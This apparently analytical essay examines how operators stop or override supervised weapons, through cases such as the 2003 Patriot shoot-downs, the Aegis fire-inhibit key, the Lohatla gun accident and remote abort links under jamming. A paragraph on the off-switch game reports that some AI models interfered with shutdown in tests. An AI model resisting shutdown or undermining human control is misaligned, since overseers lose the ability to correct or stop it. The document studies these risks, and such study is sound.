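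The two batteries' agreement may also have been weaker evidence than it seemed. *Machine Failing* explains that when Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce "ghost tracks" that looked like ballistic missiles. Such interference could have misled both batteries at once, in which case the second report was another result of the same fault and did not confirm the first.

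Two of the 11 engagements (18 percent) that US Patriot units carried out during the invasion were against friendly aircraft. *Machine Failing* also counts the F-16 incident, for a total of three out of 12. The coalition lost two aircraft this way in 41,000 flights, so a pilot's chance of being shot down by a Patriot was roughly 1 in 20,000 per flight. The rate of two in 11 is more useful to an operator deciding whether to believe the screen, and it is alarmingly high.

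### Automation bias

In 2004 Vane asked the Army Research Laboratory how this had happened. A team including Hawley read the inquiry documents, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train and work. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that the team found automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it.

The crews had learned this habit. Tests had shown that the Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but training did not cover this. Crews practised fixed drills and seldom had to think through an ambiguous case, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. The Army's board of inquiry said that the Patriot was too lethal for crews with such limited training. Hawley nevertheless places much of the blame on decisions that engineers, trainers and commanders made years earlier. Designers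 automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operators without finding out whether people could do it.

Automation bias only partly explains the Tornado's loss. The term implies that the Patriot crew ignored evidence against the computer's classification, but they had very little such evidence. The aircraft did not answer the IFF signal, the crew lacked the radio link that would have given them the wider air picture, and nobody had taught them which threats Iraq actually had. A more sceptical crew might have waited, but would have had few other ways to check the classification.

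Hawley goes further and argues that people supervise automation so poorly that it is in many respects unreasonable to expect them to do it reliably. He bases this on long experience and earlier research rather than a controlled trial of Patriot crews. In 1992 he wrote a paper on the dangers of automating air defence, and 12 years later a senior member of the Army's investigating team told him that it had "predicted everything that happened" in Iraq. But Hawley concedes that his field can predict the kinds of mistakes operators will make far better than their number or timing. Designers therefore have good reason to expect operators to miss some failures, but no sound way to estimate how many.

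Noticing a failure and deciding to intervene is likely to get harder as each person supervises more machines. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue that close control of each robot then becomes too restrictive. They propose that people command autonomous systems much as officers command subordinates, by stating their intent and how much risk they accept, then trusting the systems to act. This may be a sensible way to run a mission, but it looks weaker as a protection against malfunction, because the Patriot crews got into trouble by trusting the machine too readily.

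### Did operators prevent more shoot-downs?

Scharre accepts that people were in the loop for both shoot-downs, but he credits them with preventing a larger disaster. He says the operators quickly regained control of the Patriot and halted it once it became clear that it was not working properly, but the investigations support a weaker claim.

No operator called off either attack, although a Patriot crew can abort a missile in flight. The Army's board thought the tactical director had enough evidence to call off the attack on the F/A-18, and it recommended a reprimand. Hawley calls this hindsight. He doubts the launch crew knew they had engaged an aircraft, since they thought they were shooting at a missile.

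The steps that did reduce the danger came from higher command, between the incidents. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders ordered launchers kept on standby, but this failed to protect the F/A-18 ten days later. The Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, then withdrew their authority to fire even in self-defence, and the units launched no more missiles during the invasion.

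One account hints at a more immediate intervention. The Register (2004) quotes a witness describing a technician from Raytheon, the Patriot's manufacturer, bursting through a door and shouting "Don't shoot! Don't shoot!" If the warning prevented a launch, the intervention came from someone outside the crew.

Scharre's comparison with a fully autonomous Patriot still holds. If nobody had been able to put the launchers on standby or withdraw permission to fire, any aircraft with a broken IFF that descended towards a battery would have remained in danger. But people took days to stop the Patriot, which works only when failures come days apart, as these did. Its record offers almost no evidence that an operator can catch a failure as it happens.

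### When stopping is the mistake

The Air Force's decision protected friendly pilots, but people on the ground might have died if Iraq had fired another ballistic missile at a crowded base. Under the new rules, a Patriot battery needed specific authorisation for each shot, and ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that. Hawley says the change in essence took the Patriot out of the fight, and that luckily there were no more missiles to shoot at.

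An operator who is unsure whether a weapon is failing faces the same choice. Let *p* be the probability that it is failing, *H* the harm that stopping it would avert if it is, and *L* the loss that stopping it would cause if it was right. On average, stopping averts *p × H* and costs *(1 − p) × L*. It is therefore worth doing when

**p > L / (H + L)**

Let *L* be the harm from stopping a weapon that is working correctly, and *H* the harm from letting a failing one continue. If the two are equal, the operator should stop the weapon as soon as failure is more likely than not. If *L* is ten times *H*, the operator must be about 91 percent sure that the weapon is wrong. A crew that believes a missile is about to hit a base full of soldiers is in roughly that position, so it may be reluctant to interfere without being lazy or trusting the machine blindly. Fear of blame for a wrong override may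 raise the threshold further. If *H* is ten times *L*, a suspicion of about 9 percent is enough. Petrov risked contributing to a nuclear war if he trusted a false alarm, so even a slight doubt was worth acting on.

The Patriot's record gives a rough value for *p*. Two of the 11 engagements were mistakes, which makes 18 percent. A crew that knew only this would have been right to fire unless it thought that shooting down a friendly aircraft was at least four and a half times as bad as letting a missile through. (The record leaves out any false alarms that crews dismissed, so the share of alarms that were false may have been higher.)

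However, all nine of the real targets were ballistic missiles. The only target that a US Patriot battery engaged as an anti-radiation missile during the invasion was the Tornado. An operator who knew what weapons Iraq had could have been much more suspicious of that alarm than of a report of a ballistic missile. The British board found that training had focused on generic threats and neglected both the threats specific to Iraq and the recognition of false alarms. Training in those two areas would have given the crew a better estimate of *p*, and faster reactions could not have made up for its absence.

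The formula covers only two choices, stopping now and not stopping at all, but real operators have others. They can wait a few seconds, which may settle the question, as it probably would have with the Tornado, although waiting is dangerous if the missile is real. Operators can also call off a single attack instead of shutting down the whole system. This leaves the weapon ready for the next target, so *L* is smaller and they can reasonably act on weaker evidence.

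Delay also raises the threshold for intervening, because a failing weapon keeps firing while the operator thinks, leaving less harm to avert. If *H* and *L* start out equal and half of the avoidable harm is done before the operator decides, the threshold rises from 50 percent to 67 percent. An operator whose confidence that the weapon is failing grows slowly may never reach the rising threshold.

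### Training, displays and a second look

To give crews better information after 2003, the Army added satellite radio at battalion headquarters and changed the software to identify and classify aircraft more accurately, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004). It also changed the training, and Hawley reports that trainees now practise incidents like those in Iraq and learn how to question the system's classifications. But he found that the courses had not become much longer, and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events departed from the script.

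Hawley's team had wanted a more thorough reform. *Not by widgets alone* (Hawley, *Armed Forces Journal*, 2011) describes a trial course the team worked on with the Air Defense School, in which expert instructors led soldiers from an operational Patriot unit through practice designed to build judgement. The results were good, and the Army let units buy the extra training equipment, but it did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered the important part. The Army also kept moving people between jobs, although research suggested that an operator needs several years of full-time work to become properly competent.

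Clearer displays would help with mistakes like the one in Hawley's account of the F/A-18. The tactical director needed a display that showed the batteries were in automatic mode and, ideally, warned that "ready" would make them fire. But displays can't prevent every mistake. The Vincennes crew shot down an airliner even though the ship's screens had its correct altitude. Each added warning also gives a busy crew more to read.

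The Army later gave the Patriot a setting called Weapon Safe, in which the system fires only if an operator explicitly approves each engagement. This has the same effect as keeping the launchers on standby, but needs no separate "ready" order that somebody could misunderstand. The setting turns a supervised weapon back into a semi-autonomous one. Hawley accepts that this will not always work, since a mass missile attack could overwhelm operators who had to approve every shot.

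C-RAM, the rocket and mortar defence, is designed so that a person must confirm every target. The operators who shot down the Tornado also had to approve the engagement, and that check failed to protect it. C-RAM has the advantage of a separate software safeguard that keeps the gun from firing near friendly aircraft. Scharre points out that the software can track these aircraft more precisely and reliably than a person could.

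An approval step adds little if the operator sees only the computer's conclusion. The crew that shot down the Tornado saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile and, in effect, had to decide whether to believe it. C-RAM's operators have a narrower question to answer, and the software's no-fire zones still protect aircraft if an operator answers carelessly. But automation bias can affect this design too, because an operator who has correctly pressed the approval button hundreds of times may stop looking closely.

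### A five-second rule

In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and defensive systems that cannot tolerate any delay would be exempt.

ARI argues that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal understanding of a situation, that their understanding improves until about seven seconds, and that more time adds little. It cites a laboratory study of how long drivers of automated cars need to take in their surroundings, along with a Canadian military report on telling friend from foe. The findings about drivers may not apply well to an air defence crew, because a driver knows what a road normally looks like and has one vehicle to think about, while the crew that shot down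 the Tornado had up to 50 tracks. Five seconds is probably too short for a case like that, and ARI calls it a minimum that would be of little use without good training and displays.

The Patriot shoot-downs are weaker support for the rule than ARI suggests. ARI says the operator in the Tornado case had less than ten seconds and credits the figure to Hawley, who gives no such number in *Patriot Wars*. The Ministry of Defence put the time at about one minute. If a minute was not enough to save the Tornado, a guaranteed five seconds would not have been either. The exemption would also probably cover the Patriot, the Phalanx and most of the other supervised weapons now in service. There is good reason for the exemption, since a missile at the speed of sound covers about 1.7 kilometres in five seconds, and a ship's last line of defence may not have that long.

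The rule would matter more for weapons that search for targets, such as attack drones, for which a five-second pause often does little harm. ARI also points out that anyone who wanted to remove the human decision would have to justify doing so, whereas without a rule a change of settings can remove it. If the weapon fired by itself when the five seconds ran out, it would still be a supervised weapon, and a distracted operator would be no protection. But ARI says that the rule would make semi-autonomous operation the default, which implies that the weapon would have to wait for the operator's answer.

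## Switches, power cuts and physical access to the weapon

An operator can stop a weapon with a console command, a switch in the firing circuit, or a power cut. The console command works only if much of the weapon is still functioning. The switch blocks the shot whatever the computer does. Cutting the power shuts down everything that runs on it, which may include the radar.

### The key on an Aegis ship

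Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes a hardware stop in unusual detail for a public source. At the US Navy's Aegis training centre in Virginia, the commander, Captain Pete Galluch, had a crew show Scharre the system's four firing settings. In Manual, Semi-Auto and Auto SM, the computer does progressively more to prepare a shot, but a person has to take the last step. In Auto-Special, the ship fires by itself at anything that meets criteria its captain has approved, unless someone intervenes.

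The Fire Inhibit Switch is separate from those settings, which are all software, and it takes a key. When a sailor inserts the key, a red light comes on and the weapons can't fire. Turning the key to the right changes the light to green and allows the weapons to fire. Galluch says that "there is no voltage that can be applied to light the wick" when the key is at red or removed.

In the demonstration, the key stayed at red even in Auto-Special until a simulated threat appeared on the screen. The tactical action officer, who runs the ship's weapons for the captain, then turned the key to green. The computer fired within a few seconds, and the officer immediately turned it back to red.

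A normal stop button protects people only if somebody notices a failure and presses it. The Aegis key also protects them when nobody reacts, as long as the crew keeps it at red. If the software then wrongly picked out an airliner, the ship would not fire. But the demonstration involved one threat at a time. Auto-Special is meant for attacks with more missiles than the ten or twelve people on watch can handle, when they would presumably have to leave the key at green. The key would then work like a normal stop button and depend on how quickly the officer reacts.

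The key also helps crews find faults safely. When a ship arrives in a new area, its crew runs the automatic settings with the weapons disabled to see whether anything there would trigger the weapons. Scharre points out that this tests the settings only against peacetime traffic. The key does not help when the crew mistakenly decides to fire, as on the Vincennes.

### Emergency stops and temporary ones

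Factory engineers have thought about stop controls for much longer than weapon designers have had to. The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, divides stops into three categories. A category 0 stop cuts power to the moving parts immediately, though they may coast to a halt. A category 1 stop uses power to halt the parts, then cuts it. A category 2 stop halts them but leaves the power on. An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, because a machine that still has power could start again. A related standard, ISO 13850, requires an emergency stop to remain in effect until someone resets it, and the reset alone must not restart the machine.

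The choice matters with a heavy gun because if the crew cuts all power while the mount is swinging, the barrel may drift until it points at something else. Braking it first takes longer but leaves it pointing in a known direction. A sensible design would probably block the firing circuit immediately, then brake the mount before cutting its power. Putting a gun on standby is more like a category 2 stop, because the gun still has power and the crew relies on the controls to keep it from moving or firing.

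Some weapons need no electricity to keep firing, so cutting the power would not stop them. In a runaway machine gun, the energy of each shot loads the next. A small metal part called the sear normally prevents runaway fire by holding the mechanism back. Scharre, a former infantryman, recalls a soldier in Afghanistan taking apart a loaded light machine gun when the sear came out. The gun sprayed bullets across the outpost until someone broke the ammunition belt.

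Some stops should be temporary. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, distinguishes an emergency stop, which ends a process, from an intervention, which changes it temporarily and then lets the automation resume. In one of his examples, a car is parking itself, and the driver might pause it while small children pass, take over the steering for a moment, or make it keep further from a tree this time. Afterwards the car returns to normal by itself, so the driver doesn't have to remember to switch it back.

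That would suit a weapon that is working properly in a situation that has changed, such as a ship's gun when a friendly helicopter is about to fly past. It would be dangerous if the weapon had failed, because the weapon would resume firing with the same fault. Operators often can't tell at first which has happened, so a weapon should normally stay stopped until a person releases it. However, a tired crew may forget to turn its defences back on.

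### Why the stop needs its own path

Scharre's example of a common-mode failure is the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. Its designers had prepared it for earthquakes, floods and a loss of outside power. When an earthquake cut the power in 2011, the reactors shut down and the backup generators started, as planned. Then a tsunami more than 40 feet high came over the 30-foot flood walls and knocked out 12 of the 13 generators. The backup supply was designed to be separate from the main one, but a single event, the earthquake and its tsunami, disabled both.

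A stop button has the same weakness if its signal passes through the computer it is supposed to stop. Let *c* be the share of weapon failures that also disable the stop control, and *b* the chance that the control fails for some unrelated reason. Then, for a weapon that is already failing,

**chance that the stop doesn't work = c + (1 − c) × b**

Suppose the stop control fails independently of the weapon once in every 1,000 uses. If nothing links the control's failures to the weapon's faults, *c* is zero and the crew will be able to stop a failing weapon 99.9 percent of the time. If one weapon failure in ten also disables the control, the crew will be unable to stop a failing weapon about 10 percent of the time. Making the control itself ten times as reliable would barely change that figure. To reduce it, the designers would have to separate the control from whatever causes the shared failures.

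Scharre stresses a crew's wired controls and its ability to disable the hardware because a remote operator has to act through software. A single enemy hack could make the weapon attack the wrong targets and also prevent the operator from regaining control.

Physical access to the hardware matters more than a wired connection. A wired console may still send its commands through the faulty computer, in which case the wire protects against jamming but not software failure. A switch that cuts the voltage protects against both, but it has to be close at hand. A Phalanx that won't stop firing empties its magazine in about 21 seconds, and a sailor might well need longer than that to leave the control room and find the right power supply. The best place for the switch is therefore beside the person watching the screen. That person also needs a source of information other than the computer, because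 a faulty computer may give them no reason to use the switch.

A crew can't easily add these safeguards later. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service, and recommends that certification reveal the design choices before the military awards a contract. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* gives a civilian example of designers leaving out a stop. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital started a new automated system that immediately began making more than a thousand bad trades a second. The staff had no way to stop it, and by Scharre's account the firm was bankrupt within 45 minutes.

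If a weapon's controller has learned its behaviour instead of following written rules, designers may also have to consider whether it has an incentive to allow shutdown. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this problem in 2016 as the off-switch game. A robot can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide, and it is uncertain how much the person would value the action. Suppose it estimates that the action is equally likely to bring a benefit of 10 or a loss of 6. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth nothing. Waiting is worth 5, because the person will allow the action if it is good and prevent it if it is bad. The robot has no incentive to wait if it is certain what the person wants, and less incentive if the person makes mistakes. With these numbers, it would do better to ignore a person who is wrong more than 37.5 percent of the time.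 Some AI models have interfered with shutdown in tests, and Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in an international statement of research priorities, describe behaviour that undermines human control as a major challenge for safety testing. A switch that cuts the voltage to the firing circuit does not depend on the controller's cooperation.

### The gun at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007 an anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured 15 during an exercise at the Lohatla training centre. Some news reports described a robot cannon on a rampage. Scharre says the gun was not an autonomous weapon, and the official account supports him.

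In *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*, the defence minister, Lekota (2007), describes eight twin-barrelled 35 mm guns lined up 20 metres apart to fire at ground targets. The guns had an electric mode, in which a computer kept the barrels within set boundaries, but on the day of the accident the crews were using the manual mode, aiming each gun and then clamping it in position. The gun at the right-hand end stopped working, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. When its crew resumed, the gun swung left, towards the other seven, and one barrel fired 15 to 20 shells in under a second.

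Other accounts give different figures. Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) reports that Lekota told parliament the burst lasted an eighth of a second. That would be at least 120 shells a second from a single barrel, well above the Phalanx's 75 rounds a second, so "under a second" is easier to believe. Engelbrecht's *Software acquitted* (2008) gives eight shells in two seconds. In the earliest press version, which Mail & Guardian's *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (2007) repeated from another newspaper, the gun fired hundreds of shells and emptied a twin 250-round magazine while an artillery officer risked her life trying to stop it. Lekota said each magazine could hold 137 rounds and mentioned no such attempt.

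*Army of None* repeats the story of the officer, and she may well have tried to stop the firing. But if the burst lasted two seconds or less, she had almost no chance of shortening it. Lekota did not explain why the burst ended when it did, with most of the ammunition apparently unused.

The cause was also disputed at first, and ITWeb reported at the time that the military was investigating a possible software fault. In January 2008 a board of inquiry concluded that the failure was mechanical. *Lekota: Lohatla deaths were an accident* (Semono, 2008) reports that the connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken. The board found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type and recommended a redesign. A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa. Engelbrecht reports that the police also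 ruled out a software fault.

Richard Young, who ran a defence technology company, told Engelbrecht he was sure there had been negligence. From the information he had, it seemed that nobody had fitted the gun's end-stops, which would have kept it from turning too far and disconnected its electrical and hydraulic systems. The public could not easily check this against the board's findings. A later defence minister, Lindiwe Sisulu, confirmed that the report was complete, but in Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT* an opposition party was still demanding its publication.

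Lohatla weakens the case for relying on physical access. The gun had a crew of four beside it, and no enemy or faulty software obstructed them, but the burst was over before they could act. Soldiers close enough to intervene were also at risk of being hit. End-stops could have worked because they would already have been in place and would not have depended on anyone reacting.

### The Phalanx accidents

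On 4 June 1996, during an exercise west of Hawaii, the Phalanx gun on the Japanese destroyer Yuugiri shot down the American A-6E attack aircraft that was towing its target. Both crew members ejected, and the destroyer rescued them. Japanese investigators blamed human error, finding that the gunnery officer gave the order to fire before anyone had contacted the aircraft to confirm its position, according to The Virginian-Pilot. They also faulted the captain for not catching the mistake. In the first reports, the newspaper had quoted a Japanese official who thought a mechanical failure might be to blame, and other officials had said the gun's programming should have kept it from hitting the aircraft.

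Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 57173*, which relies on unofficial sources, says the aircraft was flying at 340 knots with the target 5.5 to 6 kilometres behind it. At that speed the target was a little over half a minute behind the aircraft, so a short wait might have prevented the accident. Once the gun was firing, at close to 50 rounds a second, pressing a stop button would probably have been too late. The Phalanx has since gained cameras that point where the gun points. TWZ's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* notes that they let operators check by eye whether a target is friendly.

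Two American ships have also hit others with the Phalanx, though the public record is thinner. During a gunnery exercise off Virginia in October 1989, rounds from the USS El Paso's gun hit the USS Iwo Jima, killing an officer and injuring another sailor. According to histories of the 1991 Gulf War, the frigate USS Jarrett's gun fired at decoys launched by the battleship USS Missouri and hit the battleship. TWZ's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* says the Jarrett's gun did not fire at the Iraqi missile that prompted the decoys, because the missile was out of range. That leaves open whether it fired at the decoys.

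The crew of the USS Gettysburg had more time to react when it shot down a Navy fighter in December 2024. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos*, someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." But the investigation found that for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, the battle watch captain did not order anyone to break off the engagement, hold fire or cease fire. Aegis ships have both a hardware cut-out and a way to abort missiles, so it is more likely that no one decided to stop the engagement than that the crew had no way to stop it.

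| Accident | Fault | Possible way to stop it | Time | Was an override tried? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine gun, Afghanistan | Sear came out | Break the ammunition belt | Not reported | Yes, and it worked |
| Oerlikon gun, 2007 | Broken connection in the turning gear | None that was fast enough | Two seconds or less in later accounts | Yes, in press reports, but too late |
| USS El Paso, 1989 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
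| Yuugiri, 1996 | Order to fire given too early | Delay the order | Not reported | None reported |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Friendly aircraft misidentified | Orders to stop, missile abort | Almost five minutes without an order | No |

These cases are too few to calculate a success rate, and crews that stop a weapon before it hurts anyone rarely make the news. But a better switch would probably not have helped in the two best-documented naval accidents, those involving the Yuugiri and the Gettysburg, because nobody tried to use the controls the ships already had.

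### What a switch cannot undo

Turning the Aegis key to red prevents the next launch but does not affect a missile already in the air, which needs a separate command to stop it. In Galluch's demonstration, the crew pressed a button after an Auto-Special launch, and a few seconds later the simulated missile destroyed itself. American air defence crews therefore need to be careful about which order they give, because "cease fire" traditionally lets missiles in flight continue to their targets, whereas "hold fire" is an emergency order to stop them too, if possible.

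The order of the steps also matters, because a crew that cut all the power first could lose the equipment it needs to send the abort command. Even a working abort command has to arrive in time. The pilot of the fighter that the Gettysburg shot down saw the missile correct its course towards the aircraft, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*.

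Disabling a defensive weapon also exposes the people it protects. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* says the crew put the ship's Phalanx in standby mode at 9:08 p.m., at about the time the pilot fired the second missile. A minute later a lookout reported an incoming missile, but the warning did not reach the officer who needed it. The crew was preparing for a possible attack and had not yet enabled the gun to fire, so this was not an override. But a crew that switches off its gun because of a suspected fault takes the same risk.

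Disabling a weapon is less risky when another weapon can stop the same threat. When an Iraqi missile approached the Missouri in 1991, the crew switched the battleship's four Phalanx guns from standby to automatic. The guns never fired, because the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot the missile down first. With a second ship nearby, a crew that doubts its weapon can reasonably disable it on weaker evidence than a crew on a lone ship would need.

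An enemy might also gain physical access to the weapon. Scharre thinks that unattended vehicles that have lost contact with their operators may need some automatic protection against tampering, preferably non-lethal. But a technician who walks up to a faulty vehicle to cut its power may look exactly like an intruder, especially if the fault is in the sensors. A locked cover that takes an enemy ten minutes to open could delay the weapon's own crew for just as long if the electronic lock has also failed.

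One answer is to make the weapon easy to stop and hard to start. The Aegis key works roughly this way, since removing it disables the weapons until someone puts it back. With this design, an intruder could stop an unattended gun but could not use it against its owners. However, a military may not want a weapon that any intruder can switch off, since more attackers may follow. This conflict hardly arises on a crewed ship, where the people near the switch are already trusted. It is harder to resolve on uncrewed vehicles and vessels, where American policy now allows supervised weapons. To reach the switch there, a technician would have to approach a weapon that may still be firing.

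## Stopping a weapon from a distance

An operator who supervises an uncrewed vehicle from miles away cannot cut its power by hand. The operator can stop it only by sending a message, which the weapon's software has to receive, check and carry out. Remote supervision therefore replaces a physical safeguard with a software one and brings back the risk of common-mode failure.

### From the camera to the weapon

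A remote stop has four steps. The weapon's sensors send back a picture, and the operator uses it to decide what to do. The operator's equipment then sends a command with a code that proves where the command came from. The weapon checks the code and turns away, holds its fire or shuts down.

Stopping a weapon from a distance takes time. For remotely piloted aircraft such as the Predator, the link alone can add up to three seconds, according to *Why the Next Fighter Will Be Manned, and the One After That* (Pietrucha, 2015). Pietrucha, a US Air Force colonel with 156 combat missions, thought that a pilot at the end of such a lag was "in the wrong place". Scharre replied in *Yes, Unmanned Combat Aircraft are the Future* (War on the Rocks) that the lag comes from relaying signals through several satellites and ground stations, and that direct radio would reduce it. But direct radio needs a person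 or a relay aircraft within line of sight of the weapon, and a signal the enemy can detect reveals a stealthy aircraft's position.

Jamming often blocks the video an operator needs to decide whether to intervene. An engineer quoted in GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* says that Russia is trying to blind Ukrainian drone pilots by filling the video feed with static, not to seize control of the drones. Analogue video is easy to find and overpower because it uses a strong signal spread over a wide band. A pilot who loses the video but keeps the control channel could still send a stop command, but would have to guess whether one was needed.

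Spoofing, which feeds a drone false satellite signals, can mislead the operator even when the picture is clear. If the signals give the drone the wrong position, the operator may see a truck on the friendly side of the front and believe it is on the enemy side. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) describes one remedy, in which the drone compares the roads, rivers and shape of the land seen by its camera with stored satellite images, so it does not need the satellite signal.

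Scharre considers command authentication essential for any networked weapon. Without it, an enemy could send false stop commands or false targets. Authentication prevents forged commands, but an enemy can still jam genuine ones. It also adds a way to fail, since a weapon loaded with the wrong codes would reject a genuine stop command. Similarly, nobody had loaded the code that would have let the Patriot battery recognise the British Tornado it shot down.

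An enemy who has broken into the weapon's software can interfere with it without forging anything. Scharre cites two hackers who revealed in 2015 that they could remotely take over the transmission, steering and brakes of certain car models on the road. The driver could reach the brake pedal, but its effect on the wheels depended on software.

Distance also makes it harder to work out what has gone wrong. Pietrucha describes a Predator that was returning to Jalalabad in Afghanistan on 26 October 2012 when its crew received a warning that part of the propeller mechanism was overheating. While trying to fix the problem, the pilot briefly set the propeller to an angle that produced reverse thrust, where it stuck. The pilot shut down the engine and, with no suitable landing place in gliding range, deliberately crashed the drone into empty terrain. Investigators blamed a mechanical failure and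 unnecessary movements of the propeller control, and found that faults in the checklist and simulator training had contributed. The deliberate crash was a remote override that protected people on the ground, but it required a working link and empty terrain within reach.

### Calling off an attack in flight

In 1999, an F-15E crew used a working data link to steer a bomb away from a Serbian church. The weapon, an AGM-130 with a 2,000-pound warhead, was flying towards coordinates that the air operations centre had supplied. According to Pietrucha, who later reviewed the recording of their conversation, the crew first thought they saw a tower, then realised it was a church, and then looked for something else that might be the target. This took nine of the last 12 seconds, which left three to turn the bomb away.

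An abort in flight can work only if

**time left when the sign appears > link delay + decision time + time to turn away**

With a three-second link delay, the crew's command would have reached the bomb just as it hit the church. The crew avoided this delay because they were in an aircraft near the weapon, not on another continent.

They also needed a picture good enough to recognise a church. Scharre reproduced the image in War on the Rocks as a file of only 15 kilobytes, and the church is still easy to identify. He added that a 1990s telephone modem could send two similar 12-kilobyte pictures every second, but he seems to have confused bits with bytes. Such a modem carried 56 kilobits, or seven kilobytes, a second, so the church picture would have taken just over two seconds to arrive. Scharre is still right that a link much too slow for video can show an operator what the weapon is about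 to hit, but a two-second wait would have left the Kosovo crew less than a second to turn the bomb.

The recording helped other crews decide faster. Two weeks later Pietrucha led a flight of four aircraft that also found a church in its sights, and the crews steered their weapons away. A second group of four, forewarned, found a private car and a busload of nuns at its target and brought its weapons home. After the first incident, the crews had good reason to doubt their coordinates.

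Loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they attack something, differ in how well an operator can stop them after launch. AeroVironment, which makes the American Switchblade, advertises a "wave-off" feature that lets the operator call off an attack and choose another target. The Israeli Harop, a successor to the Harpy, carries a camera and can break off a dive and resume circling. Operators may not be able to recall the Harpy itself. If the first of ten Harops dived into a friendly radar, the crew could call off the nine still in the air, provided that the link reached all of them and someone was watching.

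A munition's model is not always enough to tell how its crew used it. Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, lists Russia's Lancet and Ukraine's Punisher among weapons with a fully autonomous mode. He adds that it is unclear whether anyone has used them in that mode, because a person normally supervises both.

### Three designs for a lost link

No radio link is perfectly reliable, so designers have to decide beforehand what a weapon will do when it loses contact. Scharre distinguishes three designs. A *fail-safe* weapon attacks only targets that a person has already approved and defends itself only by jamming or other non-lethal means. A *fail-dangerous* weapon also attacks only approved targets but may use limited lethal force to defend itself. A *fail-deadly* weapon may attack targets that nobody has approved and may defend itself with lethal force.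 Since 2012 the United States has required that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles choose no new targets after losing contact.

Suppose a drone with four missiles is searching for enemy missile launchers. Its operator approves an attack on one parked launcher, and then the enemy jams the link between the operator and the drone for an hour. A friendly truck then drives into the search area, and the drone's software wrongly classifies it as another launcher. With a working link, the operator could look at the picture and reject the truck as a target.

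The fail-safe drone does not attack the truck, because nobody approved the truck as a target. It may still attack the parked launcher, and nobody can call off that attack, even if the truck has stopped right beside the launcher. If the soldiers in the truck mistake the drone for an enemy and shoot at it, it can jam them or fly away but cannot shoot back.

**Fail-dangerous.** The truck is safe unless the soldiers shoot at the drone, which may then fire back at them. Friendly forces sometimes attack each other's equipment, as when an F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery in Iraq. With this design, shooting down a faulty drone is also risky, because the drone may treat the attempt as an attack.

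A fail-deadly drone attacks the truck. If another friendly vehicle triggers the same fault every ten minutes, the drone will fire its last missile half an hour after the first, while the operator is still cut off.

The fail-deadly design has an advantage when an enemy jams communications. A fail-safe drone does not attack without approval, so jamming its link protects any target the operator has not yet approved. If the drone is defending troops from a real attack, some of them may die because it does not fire. Scharre accepts that fail-deadly operation may sometimes carry less overall risk to friendly forces. But he doubts that militaries need it much for offensive attacks, because a person in a nearby vehicle could approve targets over a short-range link that resists jamming.

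### How jamming changed Ukraine's drones

To keep pilots connected to their drones, Ukrainian units use unusual frequencies and relay signals through repeaters, according to GIS Reports. They have also adopted terminal guidance, in which the pilot flies the drone near a target and locks on to it, and software steers the last stretch without needing a link. Trench Art dates the large-scale use of this guidance to 2025 on small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies through a camera, and to 2026 on longer-range fixed-wing drones. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot said that without such guidance he could not have hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away.

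The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes an attack on warehouses in the occupied village of Borysivka, where Russian jammers had already stopped two ordinary drones. The third drone was a Bumblebee, made by a venture led by former Google head Eric Schmidt. Its pilot and navigator agreed on a building, and the pilot flipped a switch to let the software take over. The Bumblebee's link failed during the dive, but the drone continued and exploded against an outside wall. Another drone was filming, so people could still watch the attack after the link failed, but they could no longer use that link to call it off.

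In Scharre's terms, the Bumblebee failed safe because it attacked only what a person had selected. A fail-safe weapon will not select a new target after losing its link, but it may still complete an attack that its operator would have cancelled by then. For example, the AGM-130 in Kosovo could have failed safe and still destroyed the church if it had lost its link and continued to its coordinates.

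Longer lock ranges make this more likely. Underdog, a guidance module that the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics sells for other makers' drones, could at first take control 400 metres from the target. By the summer of 2025 it could do so from 2,000 metres. At an assumed speed of 100 kilometres an hour, this raised the time the drone might fly without its pilot from about 14 seconds to 72, long enough for a civilian car to pull up beside the target. By the end of 2025 the company had supplied more than 50,000 modules to front-line units.

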